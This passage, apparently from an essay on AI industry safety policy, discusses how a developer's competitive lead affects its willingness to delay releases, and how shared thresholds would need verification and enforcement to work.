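A developer's position relative to its competitors also matters. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest public model, could hold back its own large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. A leader loses less by waiting than a company in second place does, which is the reasoning behind the condition in version 3 of Anthropic's policy. But a developer without a lead may have a model just as dangerous as the leader's, and under that condition it would have less reason to stop.

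Companies have proposed shared thresholds to address this problem. If every developer has to meet the same standard, none loses ground by meeting it. This works only if each can see that the others comply, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI has proposed no one to verify compliance and no penalty for a breach. Under Amodei's version, the state would do both, but it could bind only the companies within its reach. He called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer can keep some of a lead that small after a few days of extra testing, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and perhaps after the several weeks that Astra took, but it could lose all of it if a capability takes a year to rule out.
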